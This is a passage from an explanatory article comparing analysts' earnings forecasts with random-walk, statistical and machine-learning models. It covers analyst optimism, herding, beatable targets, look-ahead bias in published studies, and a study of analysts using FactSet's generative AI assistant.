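The analysts' lead over the last annual EPS jumps from 0.35% at eleven months to 1.34% at twelve, although forecasting should get harder as the horizon lengthens. The jump occurs because the random walk switches to an EPS that is a year older, while analysts a month earlier know almost as much as before. Updating the random walk every quarter removes most of this pattern. It also reduces the analysts' lead at one month by about three-quarters, which suggests that most of that lead was a timing advantage. (At eleven months, both random walks use the same four quarters, so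 the difference between 0.35% and 0.46% must come from the slightly different samples.)

For a share with a price-earnings ratio of 20, 1% of the price is 20% of EPS, so a lead of 0.35% of the price equals 7% of EPS, and a lead of 2.67% equals more than half. These averages are a poor guide to a typical company because a minority of very large misses has a big influence on them. At eleven months, half of the random walk's errors were between −1.6% and +1.3% of the price, while the average absolute error was about 3.8%.

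At long horizons, analysts' forecasts are less accurate than random-walk forecasts largely because they are too high. At thirty-five months, the average consensus forecast exceeded actual EPS by 3.6% of the share price, while the average random-walk forecast fell short by only 0.1%. Earnings grew at most companies but collapsed at enough others that a forecast of no change was about right on average.

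Investors seem to have allowed for some of this. Bradshaw and colleagues measured how strongly share returns were related to each forecast's errors, reasoning that prices should respond to whatever surprises investors. For forecasts one month ahead, returns were 0.43 times as strongly related to the random walk's errors as to the analysts' errors. For forecasts thirty-five months ahead, the figure was 1.10. Investors' expectations three years ahead were apparently closer to past earnings than to analysts' forecasts.

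### Which companies analysts forecast best

The full-sample averages hide large differences between companies. The table shows analysts' lead over the annual random walk for different groups in the draft. Small companies are those with sales below the median of all listed companies in the accounting database.

| Group | 11 months | 23 months | 35 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 0.35% | −0.14% | −0.41% |
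| Small companies | 0.22% | −0.47% | −1.05% |
| One or two analysts | 0.12% | −0.42% | −0.82% |
| First year in I/B/E/S | 0.18% | −0.56% | −1.16% |
| Five or more years in I/B/E/S | 0.41% | 0.03% | −0.12% |
| Smallest third of forecast changes | 0.15% | 0.27% | 0.21% |
| Largest third of forecast changes | 0.74% | −0.61% | −0.69% |
| Analysts forecast a rise | 0.00% | −0.29% | −0.42% |
| Analysts forecast a fall | 2.09% | 1.68% | 10.60% |

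For companies with at least five years in the database, analysts and the random walk are about equally accurate at thirty-five months. The draft reports that analysts do worse by 0.12% of the price, but it also gives average errors of 4.91% for analysts and 4.98% for the random walk in the same group, which would make analysts slightly more accurate. The cases where the random walk clearly does better come from young and small companies, which the early comparisons mostly left out.

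Eleven months ahead, analysts beat the random walk by much more when they predicted large changes in earnings than when they predicted small ones, probably because they were responding to definite news. Two and three years ahead, their forecasts of large changes were less accurate than the random walk.

The draft and the published paper contradict each other on forecasts of falling earnings. In the draft, analysts did much better than the random walk when they predicted a fall. This is plausible, because they predicted one in only about a sixth of cases at eleven months, and may have done so only when the bad news was clear. The 10.60% at thirty-five months comes from just 41 cases. But the abstract of the published version, *A Re-Examination of Analysts’ Superiority Over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2012), lists forecasts of negative changes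 among the conditions in which the random walk was more accurate. The results for small companies, young companies and long horizons agree across the two versions, so they are safer to rely on.

Analysts may also have improved during the sample period. In October 2000, the United States adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stopped companies from giving important news to selected analysts first. After controlling for company size, the number of analysts and several other factors, Bradshaw and colleagues found that analysts' lead was significantly larger after the rule at 32 of the 36 monthly horizons. Other things changed around the same time, so the rule may not be the reason.

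### Four and five years ahead

Lacina, Lee and Xu (2011), in *An Evaluation of Financial Analysts and Naïve Methods in Forecasting Long-Term Earnings*, extended the comparison to five years. They used the median consensus forecast from every June from 1988 to 2003 for American companies whose financial year ends in December. Analysts rarely forecast EPS for the later years directly, so most of those forecasts come from applying the long-term growth rate to the second-year forecast.

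Lacina and colleagues tested two simple alternatives. One repeats last year's EPS for all five years. The other increases it each year by the latest growth rate of the whole economy, including inflation. Using the economy's growth rate adds a drift without estimating one for each company. Errors in the table are percentages of the share price.

| Year ahead | Analysts, mean | No change, mean | Economic growth, mean | Analysts, median | No change, median | Economic growth, median |
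|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 4.45 | 4.36 | 0.98 | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 4.94 | 4.97 | 4.85 | 1.37 | 1.75 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 5.88 | 5.62 | 5.50 | 1.82 | 2.14 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 7.06 | 6.34 | 6.20 | 2.31 | 2.48 | 2.20 |

By the fifth year, analysts still had a slightly lower median error than the no-change forecast, but their largest errors were worse and gave them a higher mean error. The economic-growth forecast beat analysts on both measures. When Lacina and colleagues divided errors by forecast EPS instead, the differences in the fifth year almost disappeared. It seems fair to call the fourth and fifth years a draw, which is a poor result for analysts because they have much more information about each company than the simple forecasts use.

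Analysts did worst on companies whose earnings had recently grown fast. For companies with earnings growth above about 8.6% a year over the previous four years, the mean error in the fifth year was 6.21% for analysts and 5.07% for the economic-growth forecast. For slower-growing companies, the errors were 4.80% and 4.54%, a difference that chance could explain.

Lacina and colleagues connect this to a 2003 study by Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, which found that high growth rarely lasts. Only 12.2% of companies had above-median profit growth three years in a row, and 2.6% had it five years in a row. If each year's result were a coin toss, the figures would be 12.5% and 3.1%. Fast growth in the past therefore gives analysts little reason to expect a company to stay ahead for the next five years.

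### Loss-making companies

Bradshaw and colleagues' main sample excludes companies that made a loss in the starting year, which could have favoured the random walk. Losses tend not to last, because a company that keeps losing money must eventually recover, find a buyer or close. After a loss of $2 a share, the random walk predicts another $2 loss, and any analyst should be able to improve on that forecast.

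Leaving these companies out doesn't create look-ahead bias, since a forecaster already knows whether last year's EPS was negative, but it limits the main results to companies that made a profit the year before. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with the loss-makers included. Both the random walk and analysts forecast badly after a loss. The results up to a year ahead didn't change, and at two and three years the random walk did slightly better against analysts than in the main tests.

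Lacina and colleagues kept loss-making companies in their sample and found somewhat better results for analysts. The June forecasts they studied were made roughly 8, 20 and 32 months before the earnings announcement. At those horizons, analysts' average advantage in accuracy over a no-change forecast was 1.16%, 0.57% and 0.03% of the share price, compared with 0.95%, 0.13% and −0.19% in Bradshaw and colleagues' draft.

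Excluding loss-makers is probably not the main reason for this difference. Lacina and colleagues also required every company to report earnings for the next five years, which removed companies that failed, for which optimistic forecasts would have been especially wrong. Excluding loss-makers also doesn't explain why the analysts' lead shrinks to almost nothing by the third year, because both studies show this.

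### Using both forecasts

Analysts' long-term forecasts contain useful information even when they are no more accurate than last year's EPS. Lacina and colleagues measured this with a regression, in which every term is divided by last year's EPS:

actual EPS − last EPS = a + b × (consensus − last EPS)

The coefficient b is the weight on the consensus in a combined forecast, like λ in the earlier discussion of forecast encompassing. It was 0.82 for the first year, 0.64 for the second, 0.50 for the third, 0.46 for the fourth and 0.42 for the fifth. Suppose last year's EPS was $5 and analysts expect $8 in the fifth year. The constant a was about zero at that horizon, so the combined forecast is $5 + 0.42 × $3 = $6.26. Lacina and colleagues estimated these weights from past data after removing outliers, so the weights may not suit another period exactly.

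One simpler way to combine past earnings with analysts' views is to start from last year's EPS and apply the analysts' long-term growth rate. Lacina and colleagues found that this method forecast no better than the consensus or the economic-growth rule.

In the published version of their study, Bradshaw and colleagues instead extended the analysts' forecast for the coming year to later years. In its simplest form, if the consensus for next year is $5.50, the forecast for each of the two years after that is also $5.50. The extended forecast was more accurate at two and three years than either the random walk or the analysts' own forecasts for those years. It uses what analysts know about the coming year but leaves out their long-term growth forecasts, which seem to be the weakest part of their work. A statistical model of earnings two or three years ahead should therefore have to beat both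 this extended forecast and the consensus.

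## Why the analyst consensus errs in predictable ways

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy only if analysts make different mistakes. Suppose each analyst's error has a variance of σ², and any two analysts' errors have a correlation of ρ. Each error then combines a part that all the analysts share, with variance ρσ², and a part of the analyst's own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n forecasts divides the variance of the analysts' own errors by n but leaves the shared error untouched:

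consensus error variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.68σ² for five analysts, 0.64σ² for ten and 0.60σ² for a thousand. At this correlation, any number of analysts reduces the variance by less than 1.7 independent analysts would.

The range of analysts' forecasts can therefore make the consensus look more accurate than it is, because the range reflects only the errors that analysts don't share. With ρ = 0.6, their forecasts would typically differ from the average by 0.63σ. Someone who treated ten analysts as independent would divide this by √10 and expect the consensus to miss by about 0.20σ, when it would typically miss by 0.80σ, four times as much.

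The formula also assumes that errors average zero. If all the analysts have the same bias b, the mean squared error rises by b², however many analysts there are. A shared surprise such as a pandemic can add just as much error, but a bias is predictable, so a forecaster can try to correct it in advance.

### Are some analysts better than others?

A consensus that gave more weight to the best analysts might be more accurate, but the best analysts are hard to identify. In an appendix to *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) examined about 460,000 observations of annual EPS forecasts by 2,810 analysts. The data run from 2012 to 2019 and cover American companies with at least ten analysts.

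They calculated each analyst's average percentage error across companies, then randomly shuffled the errors among analysts who had forecast the same company in the same year at the same horizon. If some analysts were consistently good, shuffling would spread their small errors among other analysts, so the real data would contain more highly accurate analysts than the shuffled data. The two looked much the same, and the best real analysts did slightly worse than the best in the shuffled data.

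The test may have missed modest differences in skill. Knicker and colleagues divided each error by actual earnings, so a few companies with earnings close to zero could dominate an analyst's average. Still, the result suggests that weighting analysts equally loses little accuracy. It is also consistent with analysts being well informed, because analysts who know mostly the same things would be hard to tell apart.

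### Optimism a year ahead

In the same data, Knicker and colleagues found that forecasts were too high on average and the excess shrank as the announcement approached. Guedj and Bouchaud had found the same pattern for 1987 to 2004. The excess is even larger over longer horizons, as the comparison with last year's earnings showed.

Forecasts for the whole S&P 500 show the same tendency. The data firm FactSet adds up analysts' median EPS forecasts for every company in the index. Butters (2025), in *Are Industry Analysts Overestimating S&P 500 EPS For 2026?*, compares the total on 31 December with the final figure for the following year. From 2000 to 2024, the forecast was 6.2% too high on average and too high in 17 of the 25 years. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, 17 or more would be too high about 5% of the time.

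The years 2001, 2008, 2009 and 2020 account for nearly 90% of that average. Without them, the average overestimate was 0.9%. These four years also make the average very imprecise, with a standard error of at least 2.5 percentage points.

Butters is mostly right that the events of those years were hard to foresee, but recessions recur, and a forecast of average earnings should allow for the chance of one. Suppose earnings will be 99 in five years out of six and 75 in the sixth. The median is 99 and the mean is 95. An analyst who always forecasts 99 will be right in most years but about 4% too high on average. Much of the overestimate for the index could come from analysts forecasting a normal year, without any wishful thinking.

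For single companies, analysts' choices about which ones to cover may add to the optimism. If five analysts privately expect EPS of $4.00, $4.50, $5.00, $5.50 and $6.00, their average is $5.00. If the most pessimistic analyst stops covering the company, the consensus rises to $5.25 even though nobody has changed their forecast.

### Targets that companies can beat

Analysts tend to cut their earnings forecasts during the quarter, and by the time companies report, the consensus is usually too low. FactSet (2021) put the average cut in the first two months of a quarter at 3.5% over the previous five years and 3.8% over the previous fifteen. An average of 78% of companies beat the lowered forecast over five years, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026). Companies' combined earnings exceeded forecasts by an average of 7.5% over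 five years, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

If analysts cut a forecast from $1.00 to $0.965 and the company beats the lower figure by 7.5%, it earns about $1.04, which is also above the original forecast. The 3.5% cut and the 7.5% beat are averages from different periods, so the example is only a rough guide. But if analysts were just correcting their earlier optimism, only about half of companies should beat the final forecast.

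The usual explanation is that managers guide analysts towards a target the company can beat. Earnings of $1.02 look good against a forecast of $1.00 and bad against one of $1.05, and share prices now react sharply to the difference. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki reported in 2004 that forecasts fell to beatable levels most clearly when the company or its insiders sold shares after the announcement. This supports the explanation, because those sellers had the most to gain from a good surprise.

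The size of the effect varies too much for a fixed correction to be reliable. In the last quarter of 2025, analysts raised their forecasts by 0.5% (Butters, 2026, *Analysts Increased EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies for 2nd Straight Quarter*). In early November 2026, third-quarter earnings were only 2.7% above forecasts, so adding the usual 7.5% would have produced a larger error than leaving the consensus unchanged.

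### Old forecasts and herding

A consensus also lags behind the news because it mixes old forecasts with new ones. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) studied American analysts' reports from 2022 to 2024. On average, a newly revised forecast was more accurate than the median forecast of the previous 90 days by 0.435 standard deviations of all analysts' errors on the same company. They note that many reports leave the existing EPS forecast unchanged.

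Suppose five analysts each forecast earnings per share of $5.00, and then news arrives that should lower earnings by $0.50 per share. After two of them cut their forecasts to $4.50, the mean is $4.80 and the median is still $5.00. After a third does the same, the mean falls to $4.70 and the median to $4.50. The median doesn't reflect the news until most analysts have responded. Anyone who knows which forecasts are old can predict which way the consensus will move.

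Analysts herd when they move their forecasts towards those of other analysts. Herding gives them an excuse if they are wrong, because everyone else was wrong too, whereas an analyst who is wrong alone may look incompetent. If an analyst expects $4.50 but publishes $4.80 because the consensus is $5.00, the consensus reflects less of what that analyst knows. Herding also raises ρ, so analysts agree more without being more accurate.

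Guedj and Bouchaud reported in 2005 that analysts' forecasts were five to ten times closer to one another than to the actual results. If forecasts typically differ from their average by a fifth of the typical error, ρ is about 0.96 and averaging barely reduces the error. The 0.6 in the earlier example would then be far too low. This close agreement doesn't prove herding, because analysts who read the same accounts and miss the same surprises would also make similar forecasts and be wrong together.

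### Influence from managers and investment banks

Analysts get much of their information from the managers of the companies they cover, so managers' choice of words can lead them all to make the same error. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Matera (2025) examined 35,203 calls in which executives presented annual results. Matera trained models to predict analysts' forecasts and companies' later earnings from the text of the calls. Matera then used a language model to rewrite the executives' remarks, changing one feature, such as how much they spoke about uncertainty, while keeping the figures the same, and measured how much the trained models' predictions changed.

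More talk of uncertainty lowered predicted earnings by 0.41% of the share price but analysts' predicted forecasts by only 0.09%. For a $100 share with an EPS of $5, earnings fall by 41 cents and the forecast by 9 cents. Analysts also reacted too little to guidance about the future. They overreacted to an upbeat tone, which raised their predicted forecasts by 0.35% of the share price and predicted earnings by 0.26%.

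These effects are predictions from a model, since no executive gave the rewritten speeches. Some of Matera's figures also repeat exactly for different features, which may be a typing error, so the directions of the effects are more reliable than their sizes. The directions suggest that analysts give too much weight to managers' enthusiasm and too little to their warnings.

Investment banking creates a different conflict of interest. Many analysts work for banks that earn fees by arranging share issues and takeovers for the companies the analysts cover, and the bank could lose a client over a harsh report. In 2003, ten large Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their banking business had influenced their research, and to separate the two.

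Investment-banking conflicts seem to affect EPS forecasts less than other research. Lin and McNichols found in 1998 that analysts whose banks had arranged a company's share issue gave more favourable recommendations and growth forecasts than other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. This is plausible, because EPS forecasts can be checked against actual results within months. The conflict also affects only some of the analysts. If two out of ten are 10% too high, the mean rises by 2% and the median hardly moves.

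### Years when all analysts miss together

Errors on single companies largely cancel out when forecasts are added up for the whole index. If 500 companies of equal size each had an independent error of about 20%, the index error would be only about 0.9%. Larger index errors come mostly from events that affect many companies at once, or a few very large companies.

The table shows forecasts for S&P 500 EPS made about a year before each result. The error is a percentage of the final figure, and a positive error means the forecast was too high.

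| Year | Forecast | Final or latest EPS | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | – | – | +36% |
| 2008 | – | – | +43% |
| 2009 | – | – | +29% |
| 2020 | $177.60 | $139.72 | +27% |
| 2021 | $169.20 | $208.12 | −19% |
| 2024 | $244.46 | $243.02 | +0.6% |
| 2026 | $309.22 | $367.07 | −16% |

The forecasts come from FactSet, but the final figures for 2020 and 2021 come from another data firm, Refinitiv, so the definitions may differ slightly. EconomicGreenfield's *S&P500 EPS Forecasts For 2025-2027 As Of January 9, 2026* (2026) lists the Refinitiv figures.

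The forecast for 2008 was 43% too high, so earnings came in 30% below it. The error for 2009 is harder to excuse, because on 31 December 2008, months into the financial crisis, analysts still expected far more than companies earned in 2009.

In 2020, analysts first missed the fall in earnings and then underestimated the recovery. Butters (2020), in *Will the S&P 500 Report Record-High EPS in 2021?*, reports that at the end of 2019, before the pandemic, analysts expected S&P 500 earnings per share of $196.70 for 2021. By early December 2020 they had cut this to $169.20. The final figure was $208.12, so the first forecast was about 5% too low and the revised one, made with almost a year more information, was 19% too low. Analysts seem to have treated too much of the pandemic's damage as lasting.

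The recovery also affects the 0.9% average overestimate that Butters calculated without the four worst years, because that calculation leaves out the slump of 2020 but keeps the rebound of 2021. In the 2020 article, which covered 2000 to 2019 and left out only 2001, 2008 and 2009, the average was 1.9%. The average overestimate in ordinary years is therefore probably closer to 2% than to 1%.

### The underestimate of 2026

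In December 2025, analysts expected S&P 500 earnings to grow by 15.0% in 2026 (Butters, 2025, *S&P 500 CY 2026 Earnings Preview*). Growth had averaged 8.6% over the previous ten years, and given analysts' past optimism, 15.0% looked too high.

Analysts' forecast for S&P 500 earnings in 2026 turned out to be much too low. In early December 2026, Ro (2026), in *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market*, put expected growth for the year at about 34%. Société Générale's figure was 35%. For Goldman Sachs, Times of Oman's *S&P 500 earnings growth projected to slow to 11% in 2027* (2026) gives 36%, while a Taiwanese report, 陳 (2026), *華爾街喊2027美股漲 目標價一次看*, gives about 30%. MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) reports FactSet's EPS figure of $367.07, which must still include fourth-quarter estimates. That is 19% above the $309.22 that analysts expected a year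 earlier.

Two chipmakers, Micron and Nvidia, account for a large part of the surprise. EconoTimes' *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast* (2026) cites a FactSet estimate that third-quarter earnings grew by 29.0%, or 20.0% without the two companies. Even 20.0% is more than analysts had expected for the whole index, although one quarter may not represent the year.

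Correcting for analysts' usual optimism would have made the consensus forecast worse. In December 2025, Butters calculated that subtracting the average overestimate of 6.2% would lower the forecast to $290.11. On the latest figures, the consensus was 16% too low, and the corrected forecast would have been 21% too low. A correction of this size helps only when the consensus is more than about 3% too high.

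One unusual year doesn't show that the optimism has gone. FactSet's latest 25-year average is still a 5.9% overestimate, and forecasts were too high in 16 of those years. But the average depends heavily on which years it includes. If current estimates hold, the average will fall to about 4% when 2026 replaces 2001. Subtracting 5.9% from the $427.70 analysts now expect for 2027 would give $402, and subtracting 4% would give $411.

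### Analysts who use generative AI

Generative AI could help analysts update forecasts sooner and use more information. Xue and colleagues tested this with Mercury, an assistant that FactSet launched in December 2023 at no extra charge to existing subscribers. Mercury uses language models to produce charts and to answer questions with data from FactSet's databases. Using 46,853 pairs of reports and companies, the researchers compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed.

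After the launch, the reports that cited FactSet came to include 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods of analysis than the others. They were also more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. But their accuracy relative to other analysts' forecasts fell by 0.157 standard deviations. If analysts' errors on a company have a standard deviation of 10 cents, that is about 1.6 cents.

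The loss was concentrated among overloaded analysts, who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. Other analysts showed little or no loss. Xue and colleagues conclude that the tool gave the busiest analysts more information than they could check and weigh. Reports after the launch also contained more conflicting signals about earnings, and reports with more of these conflicts tended to have less accurate forecasts.

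The information itself could have become worse instead, for example if the AI invented facts. To check this, Xue and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the signals in the reports, company accounts and recent consensus forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall after the launch, even for reports by busy analysts. This evidence is limited, because a model that mostly copied the recent consensus would also show no fall. The random forest was also trained on both earlier and later years, a look-ahead bias that Xue and colleagues acknowledge. More convincingly, they found that the signals in the reports predicted future earnings as accurately after the launch as before it.

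The study's main weakness is that it measures citations of FactSet rather than use of Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the mix of analysts may have changed in ways the study couldn't control for. Some analysts in the comparison group probably used ChatGPT or similar tools. Xue and colleagues also cite research on Italy's temporary ban of ChatGPT that suggests the opposite effect, with AI making forecasts more accurate. They suggest that a general tool like ChatGPT saves analysts time on routine tasks, whereas Mercury gives them more to read.

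If individual analysts become less accurate, the consensus may not suffer much, because mistakes caused by overload would partly cancel out if each analyst made different ones. A greater danger is that many analysts might rely on the same tool and make the same mistakes. With ten analysts, an increase in the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.6 to 0.7 would raise the variance of the consensus error by 14%, even if no analyst became less accurate. The study doesn't measure whether analysts' errors have become more alike.

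## Statistical and machine-learning models against the earnings consensus

A statistical model can compete with the consensus by forecasting a company's earnings from its accounts alone or by predicting the error in the consensus. Correcting the consensus is usually easier because the model only has to detect what analysts consistently get wrong, while a model that uses only the accounts has to make up for everything analysts know that the accounts leave out.

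### Forecasts from the accounts alone

The early time-series models needed a decade or more of earnings from each company. In 2012, Hou, van Dijk and Zhang avoided this by fitting a single regression to all companies at once, using the previous ten years of data:

future earnings = a0 + a1 × assets + a2 × dividends + a3 × (1 if the company pays dividends) + a4 × earnings + a5 × (1 if it made a loss) + a6 × accruals

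The coefficients are the same for every company, so the model can forecast earnings for a company with one year of accounts and no analysts. According to *Machine learning Earnings Forecasting*, these models were meant to cover those companies and to avoid analysts' bias. The models' forecasts are generally unbiased but inaccurate, and Gerakos and Gramacy found in 2013 that some of the models did worse than a random walk.

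One likely reason is that the regression predicts total earnings in dollars, so the largest companies dominate it. An error of 5% is $500 million for a company that earns $10 billion and $500,000 for one that earns $10 million, and after squaring, the larger error counts a million times as much. The regression also assumes that a change in profit lasts equally long at a supermarket and at a mining company.

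Machine-learning models can use many more inputs and don't have to assume straight-line relationships. *Fundamental Analysis of Detailed Financial Data* uses the thousands of figures, including those in footnotes, that American companies have had to label in a computer-readable format since 2012. Its models predict whether next year's earnings will rise or fall. If one company's earnings rise and another's fall, the models give the first the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The accounts therefore contain information about future earnings, but this test doesn't show whether analysts already use it.

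Cao and You reported in 2024 that machine-learning models using financial-statement items were more accurate than both the older regressions and the consensus. Later work, discussed below, suggests that this result depends heavily on how researchers build the model.

### Predicting the consensus's error

Eric So used an accounts-based forecast differently in 2013. His regression predicts EPS from last year's earnings, accruals, asset growth, dividends, the share price and the ratio of book value to market value. He then compared the result with the consensus:

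predicted error = consensus − forecast from the regression

If the consensus is $5.50 and the regression gives $5.10, the consensus looks 40 cents too high. Eric So found that these gaps helped predict analysts' actual errors and that trading on the gaps earned abnormal returns, which suggests that investors relied too much on analysts.

But analysts may expect $5.50 because they know about a new factory, in which case the gap is the regression's error rather than theirs. Analysts are more accurate by squared error than linear forecasts like So's, according to *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023). With the 0.30 weight from the earlier example of combined forecasts, the 40-cent gap would justify lowering the consensus by only 12 cents.

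Van Binsbergen and colleagues also found that most of the returns from So's method disappeared after the 2000s. They suspect that the method's predictors did well partly because researchers chose them after seeing which variables had worked.

A more direct approach is to train the model on the errors themselves. For each past forecast, the researcher calculates the consensus minus the actual EPS and fits a model that predicts this error from information available when analysts made the forecast. The new forecast is then

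corrected forecast = consensus − predicted error

If the model finds nothing, it predicts an error of zero and leaves the consensus as it is.

### A 1.54% monthly return that disappeared

Van Binsbergen and colleagues wanted a forecast that would include what analysts know but not their bias, so they used a random forest. Each of its decision trees sorts companies into groups and forecasts each group's average earnings. In their illustration, the first split puts companies with past earnings below a threshold in one group, with a forecast EPS of $0.06, and the rest in another, with a forecast of $0.73. Further splits divide these groups. The actual forest had 2,000 trees, each fitted to a random 1% of the training data and limited to seven levels of splits, so no tree had more than 128 groups.

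The forest's inputs were the company's latest earnings, its share price and returns, 67 financial ratios, four measures of the economy and the analysts' own forecast. Even with all this public data, the forest relied most on the analysts' forecast, which had about 20% of the total importance, ahead of past earnings at 15% and the share price at 10%.

The table shows its reported accuracy from 1986 to 2019, in dollars per share. The last column, calculated from the same figures, shows a simple alternative that subtracts the analysts' average error at a given horizon from every consensus forecast at that horizon.

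| Horizon | Analysts' average error | Squared error, analysts | Squared error, random forest | Squared error, analysts minus average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | +0.028 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| Two quarters | +0.053 | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Three quarters | +0.072 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.127 |
| One year | +0.154 | 0.686 | 0.670 | 0.662 |
| Two years | +0.384 | 2.009 | 1.897 | 1.862 |

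The forest reduced the squared error by between 2% and 8%, but for annual earnings, subtracting a constant from every forecast would have reduced it by more. This comparison favors the constant, because nobody knew the average error for 1986 to 2019 in advance. Still, it suggests that much of the forest's advantage at one and two years came from lowering optimistic forecasts in general rather than from identifying which companies' forecasts were too high.

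The trading results were much more impressive. Each month, van Binsbergen and colleagues ranked stocks by the gap between the consensus and the forest's forecast, divided by the share price. Buying the fifth of stocks whose analysts were most pessimistic relative to the forest and selling the fifth whose analysts were most optimistic earned 1.46% a month, with stocks weighted by market value. The alpha, the part of the return that standard risk factors don't explain, was 1.54% a month, with a t-statistic of 5.84.

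An alpha of 1.54% a month is more than 18% a year before trading costs, and van Binsbergen and colleagues acknowledged that their results seemed large. As a check, they replaced the forest's forecasts with the earnings that companies later reported, and this perfect-foresight strategy earned many times more. The difference shows that the forest did not have perfect foresight, but it does not rule out that the forest had a small amount of future information.

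Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) concluded in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* that the forest did have future information. When they removed the look-ahead bias, the alpha disappeared, and no other machine-learning model or combination of models brought it back. Linear models were as accurate as the forest and produced better trading profits. The original study had concluded the opposite about linear models.

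#### How future earnings can get into a model

Look-ahead bias is easy to introduce with earnings forecasts, because companies publish their results weeks after the period ends. Suppose analysts forecast in October 1999 a company's earnings for the year ending that December, and the company reports in February 2000. A researcher who trains a model as of January 2000 must leave this forecast out, because its error is not yet known. If the researcher includes every forecast made up to January, the training data will contain February's results a month early. A trading strategy based on the model can then bet against the kinds of company that are about to disappoint.

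The inputs can cause the same problem. If a database dates the accounts for 1999 to 31 December, a test that relies on that date will use them in January, although investors did not see them until February.

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues blame look-ahead bias but don't specify which data entered too early, so either route is possible. Van Binsbergen and colleagues had written that they used only information available at the time, which suggests they mishandled the data by accident. They posted a corrigendum, a correction to their article, in January 2025. *Expectations Matter* (Campbell, Ham and colleagues, 2026) cites both the corrigendum and the critique.

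The bias also casts doubt on the 2023 finding that companies issued more shares when the forest's earnings forecasts were lower than analysts'. Managers often know about bad news before investors do. If the forest's forecasts contained some of that news, the gap between the two forecasts would be linked to share issues even if it couldn't have revealed analysts' optimism at the time.

#### Another attempt with analysts' errors

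*When Analysts Get It Wrong*, by Swedroe, describes a different version of the strategy, which Gao, Ma and Yuan published in February 2026. They trained a model on analysts' past errors, using 70 company characteristics and only data from before each prediction. Buying the tenth of stocks with the most pessimistic forecasts and selling the tenth with the most optimistic ones earned 0.92% a month from 1986 to 2022. When they tested a strategy based on the older measure, the gap between the consensus and a model's earnings forecast, it earned 0.15% a month with a t-statistic of 0.78, which supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion.

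It is less clear that the 0.92% comes from analysts' errors. Stocks whose forecasts the model judged too optimistic had lost 4% over the previous year, while those judged too pessimistic had gained 31%. The strategy therefore resembles a momentum strategy, and the risk factors in Swedroe's account don't include momentum. Gao, Ma and Yuan report that existing predictors don't explain their result, and analysts who update slowly could themselves cause momentum. But the strategy earned more, 1.25% a month, among companies that no analyst follows. Gao, Ma and Yuan take this as evidence that all investors react slowly to news, though it could also mean that the model had learned a general pattern in returns. The strategy replaces nearly all its stocks every month, and trading costs reduce its alpha to about 0.49%.

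### Which models beat analysts

Researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about whether machine learning forecasts earnings better than analysts do, partly because they tested different models. Campbell and colleagues therefore trained 3,024 models with different methods and settings, and compared each with analysts' historical forecasts. About 80% failed to beat the analysts.

This could explain much of the disagreement. A researcher who picked one version at random would probably conclude that analysts are better. One who tried ten and reported the best would have an 89% chance of finding a version that beat them (1 − 0.8^10). This selection problem is even greater when reporting the best of 3,024 versions, although the best settings changed little over time, which would be less likely if they had won by luck.

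Three choices mattered most, according to *Can AI beat your analyst?*, a Terry College of Business article from the university where two of the researchers work.

Models did better when trained to minimise absolute error instead of squared error. Squared error gives large misses extra weight, so a few company collapses that the model probably can't predict can strongly influence its training. The benefit also depends on how the forecasts are scored, because a model tends to do best on the measure it was trained to minimise.

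The next choice was how to tune the model's settings. Ordinary cross-validation splits the data at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on another. Some companies from 2009 will then be in the training data and others in the test data, so the model can do well by learning how bad 2009 was. Time-series cross-validation avoids this by always testing the model on years after those it trained on, as in real forecasting.

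Models that corrected the analysts' forecast did better than those that produced their own. Zhongjin Lu says that a machine without an analyst's forecast "does not perform as well as a human". This contradicts Cao and You's result. The timing of the comparison might explain part of the difference, since analysts have the least extra information just after a company publishes its annual accounts.

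Correcting the consensus may also do better than forecasting earnings directly, even when the model has the consensus as an input, because of how trees group companies. A tree may put one company with a consensus of $4.60 and another with $5.40 in the same group and forecast $5.00 for both. Averaging many trees reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. A tree that predicts analysts' errors instead might estimate that forecasts in the group are usually 5 cents too high, and so correct them to $4.55 and $5.35. This preserves the difference between the two forecasts, and the tree's limited number of groups can be used to predict analysts' errors.

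#### Where the gains are largest

The best model mainly corrected errors related to analysts' previous errors, the level of the forecast and the share price. Some, but not all, of these relationships were linear, so an ordinary regression could capture part of the gain.

The improvement was much larger for small companies. Lu calls the gain for large companies modest and says some people might call it small. Small companies often have only one analyst, so no other forecasts can offset that analyst's errors. If analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example, a single analyst's error variance is 47% higher than that of a five-analyst consensus. Lu adds that analysts who follow a popular company can check their work against one another's.

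Investors seem to know about most of these biases. Campbell and colleagues found that share prices largely allowed for the errors their best model could predict, although some of the adjustment took up to nine months. Improving on the consensus is therefore more useful for estimating earnings than for trading.

#### A lead that has narrowed

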